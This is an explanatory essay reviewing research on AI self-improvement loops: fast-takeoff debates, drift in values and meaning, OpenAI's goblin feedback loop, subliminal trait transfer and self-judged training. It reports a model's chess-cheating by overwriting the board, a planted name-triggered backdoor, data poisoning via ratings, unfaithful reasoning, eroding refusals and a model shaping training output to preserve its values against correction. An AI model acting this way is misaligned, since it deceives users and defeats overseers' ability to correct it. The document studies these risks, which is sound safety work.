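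Pope compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns", whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps. Other carmakers shouldn't conclude from this that cars in general tend to explode. Similarly, he thinks AI developers would get a human-style jump only if they did three strange things together: created an inner learning process whose objective left out human values, gave it about a billion times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run without supervision.

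### Do animals really lose what they learn?

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied that Pope's account of evolution is speculative at best. Animals pass on learning in many ways. They teach their young, the young imitate them, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. In parts of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons are mirror neurons, which fire when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another monkey do it. Kulveit thinks such neurons let animals copy a great deal of their parents' behaviour. If humans advanced so quickly simply because they could pass on learning, he argues, many other species should have done so too.

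Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution, when ideas began to spread from person to person, compete and change much faster than genes. To illustrate, he imagines a world in which repeating one particular string of 128 bits gives a human ancestor a 50% advantage in fitness. The ancestors could easily remember and teach the string, but they would gain nothing until somebody stumbled on it. If human history was like that, it would be a precedent for sudden change. Kulveit doesn't claim that it was, but he thinks nobody understands the human jump well enough to rule this out. He is equally sceptical of confident predictions that AI will repeat the jump.

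Some readers defended Pope by arguing that dams and imitated movements convey far less than speech, and that what matters is whether each generation adds to what it received. A simple model supports them. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. Knowledge levels off at 2 units if the share is 50%, at 10 units if it is 90%, and at 100 units if it is 99%. Many species could therefore pass on learning, as Kulveit says, while only one did it well enough to accumulate much. This version of Pope's account is plausible but less reassuring than the original, because raising the share from 90% to 99% multiplies the level knowledge reaches by ten.

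Kulveit also suspects that AI training involves similar waste, since a chatbot keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. A self-training loop recovers some of what the model would otherwise lose, so in Pope's terms it does for models what culture did for people.

It is hard to say how much there is to recover, but a crude comparison is possible. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. Over a year, that would be 365 times as much text as a training set of ten trillion tokens. Much of this output is repetitive or wrong, and companies already train on some of it. What remains could be large enough to matter, but the increase would be far smaller than the factor of a billion in Pope's account of evolution.

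### Two routes to a fast takeoff

Pope still thinks a fast takeoff could happen in two ways. AI systems could contribute to AI research, and progress could speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They could also seek out training data that give them new abilities. For example, a system trying to improve at bioengineering might gather and analyse biological data much faster than human scientists do.

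He expects both routes to be easier to manage than a repeat of human history, because neither would suddenly produce a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than any before it. Weak forms of both already exist, so researchers can experiment with them now. He also expects the gains to be less general. In his view, humans became versatile by extending what they taught one another into more and more fields, and AI systems would have to extend their training data in the same way.

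Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that these routes are the same mechanism that Pope credits for the human jump. He compared AI systems that improve AI research to people working out how to teach others, and AI systems that create training data to people creating lessons for their children. If an AI system could do a human researcher's work, and a company could run many fast copies of it, he saw no reason why progress wouldn't speed up by orders of magnitude. Even if automation came in stages, he thought the whole transition might take a few years, compared with centuries for industrial civilization, and he considered that sharp enough.

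Pope answered that the resemblance is low for AI research and moderate for data, but that resemblance is the wrong test because the same cause can have different effects in different settings. A stronger learning process that runs for longer makes more progress. In AI, this predicts only that existing trends will continue, whereas in human evolution it predicts a leap, because culture suddenly allowed about a billion times more learning to contribute to progress. Pope added that a sharp left turn requires more than a fast takeoff, since AI systems must also become much more general while the methods that kept them well behaved stop working. Mowshowitz expects every known method to fail after any sufficiently large increase in capability, so he thinks a fast takeoff would also lead to the other changes.

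They also disagreed about whether the human jump is evidence at all. Let J be the human jump and G a general tendency for learning systems to make such jumps. Observing J multiplies the odds of G by

P(J | G) / P(J | not G).

Pope thinks the jump was almost certain with or without G, because of how evolution works, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Mowshowitz pointed out that people would find it reassuring if humans had advanced gradually over millions of years and had cared mainly about reproduction, so the actual history must also be evidence. He is right in principle, but the evidence could be very weak. If the jump was certain given G and 95% likely without it, observing it raises the odds of G by only about 5%. If it was 20% likely without G, the odds rise fivefold. The size of the increase depends on whether Pope's explanation of the jump is correct, which Kulveit disputes.

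Pope's argument is strongest against the claim that AI must repeat human history. It gives much less reason to expect a limit on the speed of automated research, since a tenfold or hundredfold speedup would be drastic even though it is far less than a billionfold.

### Why a new field needs new data

Pope expects self-improvement through training data to run into limits because an AI system can't become competent in a new field without data from that field. He made this argument in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Chess and Go programs can produce their own data by playing against themselves. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, surpassed people because scientists already had an enormous collection of suitable examples. There is no such collection for superhuman strategic planning, or for designing nanotechnology without experiments.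 If scientists could immediately find out whether each hypothesis was true, Pope said with some exaggeration, they would have raced through science in the 1600s.

Filan objected that people have also learned general ways of doing science, which help them in every field. Pope agreed that AI systems will eventually learn more than people do from the same data, but thought they would still need the data. Inventing the gene-editing method CRISPR didn't teach its inventors how to build molecular nanotechnology.

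This concession brings Pope closer to Byrnes, who criticizes him for focusing on the amount of data and neglecting judgment. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training. But he thinks Pope explains how people produce and transmit ideas, not how they reject bad ones and build on good ones. Byrnes also doubts that the human jump was a single release of stored-up potential. He expects the next 100,000 years of human history to be even more surprising than the last 100,000, if humanity survives that long.

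Both men accept that progress takes data and judgment, but they disagree about which runs short first. That probably varies by field. Experiments in AI research can be quick, so Pope's limit is weakest there, and faster progress in that field would feed back into AI itself.

### Learning and supervision

Many safety researchers worry that AI systems will produce plans that people can't evaluate. In the AXRP interview, Pope argued that the difficulty of evaluating plans also limits what the systems can learn. To improve a system at a task, a training process needs some way to tell good attempts from bad ones, such as a set of experimental results, and people can probably use it too. For example, if a model looks up past experiments while it plans a new one, its supervisors can see which experiments it retrieved and judge whether they support the plan. If there is no way to tell good attempts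 from bad ones, people can't check the system's work, but the system can't learn to do the work well either.

This is a good argument about self-training loops because every loop needs a verifier, which people can often inspect. But a verifier that is good enough for learning may not be good enough for supervision. A timing test can show that a program runs faster without revealing that it has a security flaw. The result of a chess game shows which player was better, but not why a particular move was good. The argument is weaker still when the verifier is a version of the model, retrained in each round, because people then have to evaluate the verifier as well as the work.

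In a related objection, Filan argued that the physical world gives an AI system feedback about whether its actions work, but only people can tell it whether they approve, and people make mistakes. Poor evaluation might therefore hold back good behaviour more than ability. Pope replied that judging outcomes is usually much easier than bringing them about. For example, people can tell that a nanotechnology factory shouldn't take anyone apart, even if they don't know which 20 proteins would start its construction. This is a fair point about extreme outcomes, but people may find it much harder to judge a plan whose harmful effects are indirect or hidden.

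### Do advances in capability break alignment techniques?

Pope lists eight techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and eleven recent advances in capability, and he doesn't expect a catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 combinations. For instance, developers who learned to train a model on human ratings under OpenAI's original scaling laws could still do so after DeepMind's Chinchilla research changed the recommended balance between model size and data. Adding a system that looks up passages might upset some training settings, but he thinks ordinary engineering would fix this. The researchers behind these advances weren't even trying to keep the older techniques working.

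He makes an exception for methods that depend on the details of a model's internal structure, since different architectures may need different tools. But he told AXRP about an encouraging case involving such a method. Researchers led by Nora Belrose at EleutherAI, an AI research group, had used transformers to develop an improved method for finding how a model internally represents truth, and it worked immediately when they applied it to an LSTM.

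Pope's list is a set of predictions, and he urged researchers to test them by picking an alignment technique and a capability advance at random and measuring whether they interfere. Mowshowitz objected that all the examples come from systems of roughly similar ability, while people who expect alignment techniques to fail expect this to happen at much higher levels of ability. Pope replied that he had claimed only that having AI systems do capability research wouldn't by itself cause misalignment. That narrower claim is reasonable if AI systems make the same sorts of advances that people have made. Pope is more worried about what happens to a model's values when it repeatedly refines its own training data.

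### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on training language models, makes a more recent case for gradual progress in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026). He accepts that AI models have become central to AI development and expects them to cause momentous changes within a few years. But he thinks recursive self-improvement, in the strong sense, requires three things:

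- The loop is closed, so that models can keep improving themselves and producing further models.
- The loop amplifies itself, so that each model brings a bigger improvement than the last.
- The loop keeps running without losing efficiency to friction.

Lambert expects friction to undermine all three, so he thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He borrows the term "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Lambert also quotes a finding that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900, but this is weak evidence about AI research. Friction also doesn't guarantee linear progress, because a loop can lose a large part of every gain and still accelerate if the remainder is big enough. His prediction therefore requires losses to grow about as fast as gains.

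Lambert's first friction is that AI systems can automate only narrow research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting test text, but a lower error doesn't necessarily make a model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together while watching many measures. In training after pretraining, Lambert says, over 90% of the difficulty is in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of models but never changed his job.

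Better models could remove much of this friction. Human researchers already balance many goals, so the task is possible. AutoML programs also had far less general ability than today's models. But even an excellent AI researcher would need time to find out whether people benefit from a new model.

Lambert's second friction is that extra agents bring diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to suggest similar ideas. He cites Amdahl's law, a formula from computer architecture. If a share p of a job can be divided among n workers, the job gets faster by a factor of

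1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

Suppose that 90% of AI research can be divided among agents working in parallel. Ten agents would make the research about 5.3 times as fast, 100 agents about 9.2 times, and 10,000 agents just under 10 times. However many agents a company adds, the speedup can't exceed 10 times, because the remaining 10% of the work takes as long as before.

But the limit depends on p, which better models could raise. If they could divide up 99% of the work, the maximum speedup would be 100 instead of 10. Models that chose their own tasks and checked one another's results would remove part of the bottleneck that Lambert attributes to human supervision. That may already be happening, since Anthropic's figures show a steep rise during 2026 in the work its AI systems complete with only high-level supervision. Better models might also suggest more varied ideas, and they could choose more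 carefully which training runs to start, though they couldn't make a long run finish instantly.

The third friction is the allocation of money and computing power. Leading AI companies have to divide scarce chips between research and paying customers, and their leaders argue over which projects to support. Lambert notes that the early improvements from AI came from local optimizations costing less than $1 million a day. He doubts that companies will give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of computation to run experiments entirely by themselves. He says this friction "will never get removed", but calls it insubstantial.

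Better models can't directly remove this friction, because it comes from people's authority over resources, but they could make people more willing to give up that authority. If AI systems regularly chose better experiments than research directors did, a company that insisted on human approval might fall behind its competitors. So the friction will last only as long as companies choose to keep it, but it also gives people a chance to stop a self-improvement loop that is going wrong.

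## The case that the danger is drift, at any speed

People can stop a self-improvement loop only if they notice that something has gone wrong, and they may not notice drift. Each round changes the model a little, the model passes its tests, and its developers approve the next round. After many rounds, the model's values, or the meanings of the words it uses, may have changed a lot, even if its abilities grew slowly and predictably.

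Pope, Dudney and Engeler made the main case for this view in their 2023 research agenda. They expected AI systems to shape their own development or that of their successors, and wanted to make sure the systems "don't go insane" in the process. They didn't expect a sudden leap, because curating data with a model resembles work that people already do, and because they thought each round would bring smaller and more predictable gains than a major algorithmic advance such as the transformer. They therefore worried less about a threshold than about effects that build up over many rounds.

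### Why they worry more about data than algorithms

Their main reason is that a model gets most of its behaviour, including anything like values, from its training data. They see a parallel in people, whose values seem to come from their experiences and the brain's reward system rather than from the relative sizes of brain regions. Culture has also changed human values a great deal by changing what people learn, while the brain's basic way of learning has stayed much the same.

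They also argued that models were closer to automating data curation than AI research, but models now do both. Their remaining point is that algorithmic advances seldom disable alignment techniques. This shows at most that algorithms are fairly safe, and it is little evidence of how dangerous data are. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how data affect a model's behaviour.

### How small changes could build up

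Bias amplification is the simplest mechanism. Suppose a model is slightly biased against a group of people, and its developers ask it to remove "factually implausible" texts from its training data. It may remove too many favourable texts about the group and too few hostile ones. The next model learns from the filtered data, becomes more biased, and filters the next set of data more unfairly.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the design of the loop matters. Half of the texts about the group are favourable and half are hostile. The first model discards 10% of the hostile texts and 12% of the favourable ones. If every later model has the same bias, the hostile share grows slowly. Suppose instead that each model picks up bias from its data, discarding an extra percentage point of the favourable texts for every point by which the hostile share of its training data exceeds 50%. The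 table shows the hostile share after 1, 5 and 10 rounds.

| How the loop works | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bias in every round | 51% | 53% | 56% |
| Bias grows with the data | 51% | 55% | 72% |
| Bias grows, but each model filters the original texts afresh | 51% | 51% | 51% |

In the last row, each new model goes back to the original human texts instead of inheriting its predecessor's selection. The bias still affects every round, but the hostile share levels off at about 50.8%. A check after the first round couldn't distinguish the three loops.

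The same feedback can strengthen any mild preference, including a factual belief, a political attitude or a taste in prose. If a model rewrites text to improve its "quality", it may turn many dialects and styles into the few that it rates highly, and its successor will then find those styles even more natural. Pope and his co-authors suggest that ChatGPT's habit at the time of writing all its poems in one style may have come from a loop like this. (Loss of variety can also limit a model's abilities, a problem known as model collapse.)

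Outsiders can exploit these loops through data poisoning, planting material in the training data to change what a model learns. An attacker could prompt a chatbot to express some opinion and give the answer a high rating. If the company trains on rated conversations, the next model becomes a little more likely to express that opinion, and its output may spread the opinion further.

Semantic drift is a change in what a model's words mean. Developers control language models mainly through language, which works because the models learned from human text how instructions relate to what follows them. Training on self-made text can weaken that relation. Pope and his co-authors give the example of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a model can get more answers right while making more mistakes in its written reasoning. The reasoning then becomes a worse guide to how the model reached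 its answer. After many rounds of training, a model might misunderstand instructions and give explanations that its users misunderstand.

They also worry that what a model says may drift from the other kinds of output it produces. GPT-4 could draw simple pictures with text characters, but when given harder requests it often drew an abstract shape and described it as what the user had asked for. A programming model with the same fault could write insecure code and call it secure because the user had asked for secure code.

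Value drift is the most general of these mechanisms. Developers mostly train a model to satisfy people in a single conversation. Pope and his co-authors call this first-order alignment with human values, as distinct from second-order alignment, staying aligned through further learning. A model can have the first without the second, since ordinary training gives it no practice at noticing and correcting changes in its values. They compare this to a language model that makes a small mistake while writing, continues from it, and eventually produces nonsense because it never learned to recover.

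A future system might also know that its output will become training data. It could then choose that output to preserve or change its own values. Preserving them would prevent drift, but would also prevent developers from correcting values that were wrong from the start.

### OpenAI's goblins

A harmless version of such a feedback loop has already affected a major product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. With GPT-5.4, the company traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

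OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets researchers checked, the reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. OpenAI gave the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Some of the model's output then became fine-tuning data, and researchers found many mentions of goblins in the data for GPT-5.5. They concluded that this had created a feedback loop in which training the model on its own writing about goblins made it more likely to write about them.

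The goblin case supports the warning about self-reinforcing preferences. It also complicates the ranking of data above algorithms, because the habit began with a reward signal and the model's own data helped spread it. OpenAI didn't measure how much of the increase came from each. Its staff spotted the problem because goblins are conspicuous and funny, whereas no single word would reveal a slight tendency to flatter users or understate risks.

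### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Filtering out bad examples does not always prevent drift, because one model can pass a trait to another through data that have no visible connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only responses made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers, and trained a second model, the student, on 10,000 of them. Then they asked the student about its favourite animal. When the teacher's animal was the wolf, the chance that the student's answer mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% under the model's default instructions, and it reached 97.9% when the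 instructions called the model ChatGPT.

Cloud and colleagues explained this by the teacher and student starting from the same model. The simplest case needs only a little algebra. Let the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small change δ, which produced the trait. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each parameter. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between that change and δ is

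δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|²,

which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any subject, including lists of numbers, tends to move the student towards the teacher's parameters. The calculation doesn't say how much of the trait comes along. If the two models started from different parameters, δ also includes all their other differences, and a small step towards the teacher needn't bring the trait with it.

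Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has a different base. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a shared base isn't necessary but makes a large difference. They used small models with 160 million parameters. Among students whose preference for the teacher's preferred animal exceeded that of every comparison student, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model. It was 6.0 points when they had the same initial parameters but had read their training text in a different order, and 0.8 points when both the initial parameters and the order differed.

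Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. This kept 40–92% of the effect in one family of models but only 5–36% in another. When the numbers' frequencies carry the trait, a filter that examines one list at a time can't detect it.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model and leaves its original parameters unchanged. It disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also largely disappeared when they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. When they replaced the prompt used in training with an empty one, the wolf figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Tang and colleagues produced the effect without LoRA by fine-tuning a whole model, but that model was tiny, and longer training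 on numbers made it worse at predicting ordinary text. It remains unclear how often the effect occurs in commercial training.

More serious traits than a fondness for animals can pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. A student trained on those answers improved at counting from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, and an ordinary safety test might never include the trigger.

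They also altered a teacher so that it always tried to cheat in a chess game it couldn't win honestly, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. These students also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry much more information than the numbers alone, whereas the counting experiment needed only the teacher's written answers.

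These findings matter most when a company tries to remove a flaw by training a clean earlier model on the flawed model's filtered output. The teacher and student would then share a base, which is when the effect is strongest. But in the counting and chess experiments, the students closed only about half of the gap between the original model and the teacher. If each new model started clean and picked up half of its teacher's trait, only about 3% of the original trait would remain after five generations. For a trait to grow over many rounds, something else must reinforce it, such as a biased filter or a reward like OpenAI's.

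### Models that rewrote their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models revise their own system prompts over many rounds. Their parameters and training data stayed the same. Starting from an empty prompt, a model drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. Stroganov told the models to improve themselves, to make themselves happier, or to do whatever they liked. Each model had three runs with each instruction, for a total of 54.

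The models declared themselves finished in 31 runs. Two Claude models did so in all 18 of their runs, usually after a few rounds, while GPT-4o did so in one of nine. Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's runs to 101 rounds, and the model still hadn't stopped. These declarations were most common when models had no assigned goal (83% of runs) and least common when they were told to improve themselves (39%).

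The models' stated values stayed fairly stable. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, and no model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value. The wording changed more. In 22 runs, a model dropped its vocabulary for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty after using it in an earlier version. One Claude model cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." One GPT-4o run began by noting that an AI doesn't feel emotions as people do, but by the tenth round it had dropped every reference to being an AI.

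This is mildly reassuring about drift, but the experiment was an easy test. The same unchanged model wrote every version of the prompt, so its original training could keep pulling it back to familiar values. In a self-training loop, the model changes. Stroganov also measured the values expressed in the prompts, but not whether the models acted on them.

The study gives more reason to worry about how models judge their own changes. In a blind comparison, a model running on the older prompt chose between answers written under the old and new prompts. None of 20 changes by GPT-4o made a detectable difference, although it had described them as improvements. GPT-5.1's changes made the answers worse in eight of 18 comparisons and better in three. None of the 631 notes and explanations the models wrote while trying to improve themselves considered that an apparent gain might be chance. A self-training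 loop with a judge this poor could accumulate arbitrary changes, because nothing would reject them.

### Safety over repeated rounds

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They trained two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters for 200 steps using Absolute Zero, in which a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Every ten steps, they gave the models harmful requests and measured how often the models responded safely. The rate trended clearly downward. Safety also declined in every model they tested before and after training on self-generated data. In a separate experiment, an agent that learned to use a computer from tasks based on its own failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites that it had previously avoided.

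Some of the decline may be ordinary forgetting. Training a model on new material can weaken what it learned before, whether people or models wrote that material. Absolute Zero rewards correct code but not refusing dangerous requests, so nothing in the training loop maintains refusal. To show that self-made data are especially harmful, researchers would need to compare the model with a matching one trained for just as long on coding problems written by people.

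Safety can deteriorate even without training. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent summarize its past work over three rounds and use the lessons in later tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful programming requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its parameters hadn't changed. In other tests, models relied on misleading lessons from earlier successes. One medical agent, whose records suggested that reassurance worked well, recommended deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

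Safety also goes up and down in ordinary development. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares successive training stages of OLMo 3, an openly published model. On one test, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. In the version trained for general conversation, the rate fell to 3.0% after fine-tuning on examples, rose in the next stage, and ended at 3.9% after reinforcement learning. A temporary decline in safety is therefore not unusual, but the loops that Shao and colleagues studied had no later stage to reverse it.

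Developers can also use a model's own data to make it safer. In Constitutional AI, for example, they train a model on its own revised answers. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes Self-MOA, a method that trains small models (1–2 billion parameters) in several stages, each using about 1,000 automatically produced comparisons between answers. Safety improved by 41.2% on a collection of attacks, and the models stayed about as helpful as before. They also did 17.1% better on the attacks than models trained on a fixed set of human judgments.

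Absolute Zero selects for correct code, while Self-MOA selects for both safety and helpfulness. This suggests that the direction of drift depends more on what the loop rewards than on who wrote the data. But a loop can protect only the qualities its developers thought to include. Self-MOA's small models also had more room to improve than a carefully trained commercial model would.

### Why Pope considers the risk manageable

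Pope worries that AI systems refining their own data could drift from human values, but he considers the risk manageable. Training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations, so developers can foresee most of the effect. Companies also train models on an enormous variety of internet text, and he argues that if a small part of it could ruin their safety methods, those methods wouldn't work on today's models. He is less sure about the long-term, indirect effects of training models on other models' output.

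Later experiments have weakened his first argument. Training on number lists can change a model's favourite animal, and rewarding a playful style under one set of instructions made mentions of goblins spread to conversations without those instructions. He was less sure about indirect effects like these, but the first appeared after a single round of training and the second within a few product releases. His second argument applies best to text with millions of authors, whose errors and prejudices partly cancel out. Text from a single model has the same biases throughout, so the argument gets weaker as a model's own text replaces human text.

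Developers can limit drift by keeping some of the original human data in every round. In one experiment that Pope and his co-authors cite, researchers at Meta preserved nearly all of a model's performance on earlier tasks by reusing 1% of the old data. But choosing which examples to keep can introduce its own growing bias if each choice depends on the last. To find changes that nobody thought to test for, Pope and his co-authors propose collecting conversations from a model before and after training, grouping them by topic, and having another model label the groups. If 90% of the conversations in a group labeled "positive statements about geese" come from the newer model, training has probably made it more positive about geese.

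It also matters which earlier model each new one is compared with. Suppose a company accepts any new model whose safety score is no more than one point below its predecessor's. After 20 rounds, the score could be 20 points lower even though every model passed the test. Comparing every model with the first one would reveal the decline, however slow.

Slow progress is therefore not enough to prevent drift, but it gives developers more time to find a cause before they train the next model. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it discovered where the goblins came from, so it had to add an instruction telling the finished model to avoid them.

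## Can a model keep improving when it judges its own data?

A self-training loop can keep changing a model for as long as someone runs it, but it may stop making the model more capable after a few rounds. The three positions first disagree about how soon this happens. A loop can be a threshold in Byrnes's sense only if the model's judgment, which he calls discernment, remains better than its output in every round. People who expect ordinary research results think this advantage soon disappears, and people who worry about drift expect the model to approve its own mistakes. The hardest test is a loop in which the model relies only on its own judgment, with no program, proof checker or experiment to correct it.

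### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn the generation-verification gap into a number by comparing two averages. Let J be the average quality of a set of answers, f the answers a model gives, and f′ the answers that remain after the model filters them using its own scores. Then

gap = J(f′) − J(f).

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and its check accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it keeps 36 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 67% of the kept answers are right and the gap is 27 percentage points. In general, if a share p of the answers are right, and the check accepts a share a of the right ones and a share b of the wrong ones,

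gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Whether filtering improves the data depends only on a − b, the rate at which the next model's check accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If the check accepts 90% of both, the gap is zero and filtering doesn't help. If it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, filtering makes the data worse.

The gap can be negative. Song and colleagues measured a relative version of it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, for Qwen-1.5 models of several sizes. When the models labelled each answer right or wrong without reasoning first, the relative gap was 7.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model, −6.1% for the 14-billion one and 4.6% for the 72-billion one. When they reasoned in writing first, the figures were 4.0%, 1.8% and 3.4%. So a larger model isn't necessarily a better judge of its own work, and the way researchers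 ask for the judgment can determine whether the gap is positive.

### Why the gap closes

When a model judges its own answers, the same parameters produce both the answer and the judgment. If it has learned a false rule about probability, it will use the rule to solve a problem and again to check the solution. It is much more likely to catch a slip, such as a miscopied number, because it probably won't make the same slip twice.

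This difference alone can stop a loop, even if the check never gets worse. The wrong answers from the model above could be a mix of slips (45% of all answers) and misconceptions (15%). If its check accepts 10% of the slips and 90% of the misconceptions, it accepts 30% of all wrong answers, as before. This example assumes that each new model reproduces exactly the mix of answers it trained on.

| | Right | Slips | Misconceptions | Wrong answers the check accepts |
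|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 45% | 15% | 30% |
| After round 1 | 67% | 8% | 25% | 70% |
| After round 2 | 72% | 1% | 27% | 87% |
| After round 3 | 73% | 0% | 27% | 90% |

The first round removes most of the slips. After that, nearly all the remaining errors are misconceptions, which the check passes as readily as right answers, so accuracy levels off just below 73%. By then misconceptions have nearly doubled, from 15% of answers to 27%. The example shows why a loop can improve quickly at first and then stall. Real models' errors don't divide so neatly into slips and misconceptions, and a model can sometimes catch a misconception by checking in a different way, such as by substituting a solution back into an equation.

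A later model of the process describes the same race in terms of certainty. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, have a model write several answers to each question and pick the one it rates highest. They measure the solver's ability by how uncertain the model is about its typical answers, and the verifier's by how uncertain it is about its picks. Training minimises the second quantity,

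U = −(1/n) Σ log π(ŷᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is one of n questions, ŷᵢ is the model's pick, and π is the probability the model gives it. The correct answer appears nowhere in this formula. The model can therefore reduce U by becoming more certain of its misconceptions, and a steady fall in U is no proof that it is getting better at the task.

### Logic puzzles with and without an answer key

Researchers can measure how much a model loses by judging itself if they train it twice, once with its own verdicts and once with the true answers. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) did this with Google's Gemma 3 models in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using "knights and knaves" puzzles. Each person in a puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. If A says that B is a knave, and B says that they are both knights, then A must be a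 knight and B a knave. Adding people makes the puzzles harder.

For each puzzle, the model wrote eight solutions and judged each one 16 times. In the standard setting, a solution counted as right if at least 60% of the verdicts were "right" and as wrong if at least 60% were "wrong". Qi and colleagues discarded the rest and trained the model to prefer the solutions labelled right. In a second version, the model also criticised and revised its solutions, and it learned to prefer a revision it accepted over the draft it had rejected. The training puzzles involved two or three people, and the test puzzles involved two to eight. The table gives test accuracy after one round of training, using the best of four cut-offs for the model's verdicts.

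| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts, with revision | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

They also tested a 27-billion-parameter model, but only as a reference point and as a judge.

The smallest model gained almost nothing with one cut-off and got worse with the other three. A developer without an answer key wouldn't have known which cut-off to use. The 12-billion-parameter model came very close to its result with true answers, but it had less to gain, since even true answers added only about six points.

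Each round of self-judged training helped less than the one before. The 4-billion-parameter model went from 31.0% to 40.7%, then to 43.3% and 44.1%, gains of 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points. After three rounds, it was still below the 46.6% it reached in one round with true answers. It did slightly better, reaching 44.8%, when the second round used harder puzzles with four or five people.

Qi and colleagues describe a persistent gap of 8–13 points between self-judged and true-answer training. That range compares every self-judged method with the best true-answer result, 53.3%, which took two rounds. When the methods are compared after the same number of rounds, the gap is still large, and it grows from about 6 points after one round to 8.5 after two.

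The paper also tested the judge directly on 50 right and 50 wrong solutions. The 1-billion-parameter model accepted 16 right and 15 wrong solutions, which is close to guessing. The 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 right and 21 wrong solutions before training, and 31 right and 9 wrong after one round. Its judgment improved along with its answers, as Byrnes says human discernment does.

This makes the small gain from the second round harder to explain. Combining these rates with the model's accuracy on small puzzles gives a gap of roughly 5 points before the first round and 18 before the second, yet the first round helped far more. The sample of 100 solutions is small, and if they came from the untrained model, they may not have included the trained model's most convincing errors. Qi and colleagues also used the same puzzles in every round, so even if the larger gap produced better data,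 the model may have had little left to learn from it.

### Does self-judged training teach anything new?

Qi and colleagues think the loop mostly "sharpens" a model, making it more likely to give good answers it could already find. Their main evidence is a test in which the model gets 32 attempts at each problem and succeeds if any of them is right. Three rounds of training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate with a single attempt from 31.0% to 44.1%, but its success rate with 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. On MATH500, a collection of harder mathematics problems, the single-attempt rate rose from 75.8% to 78.3% and the 32-attempt rate from 93.8% to 94.0%.

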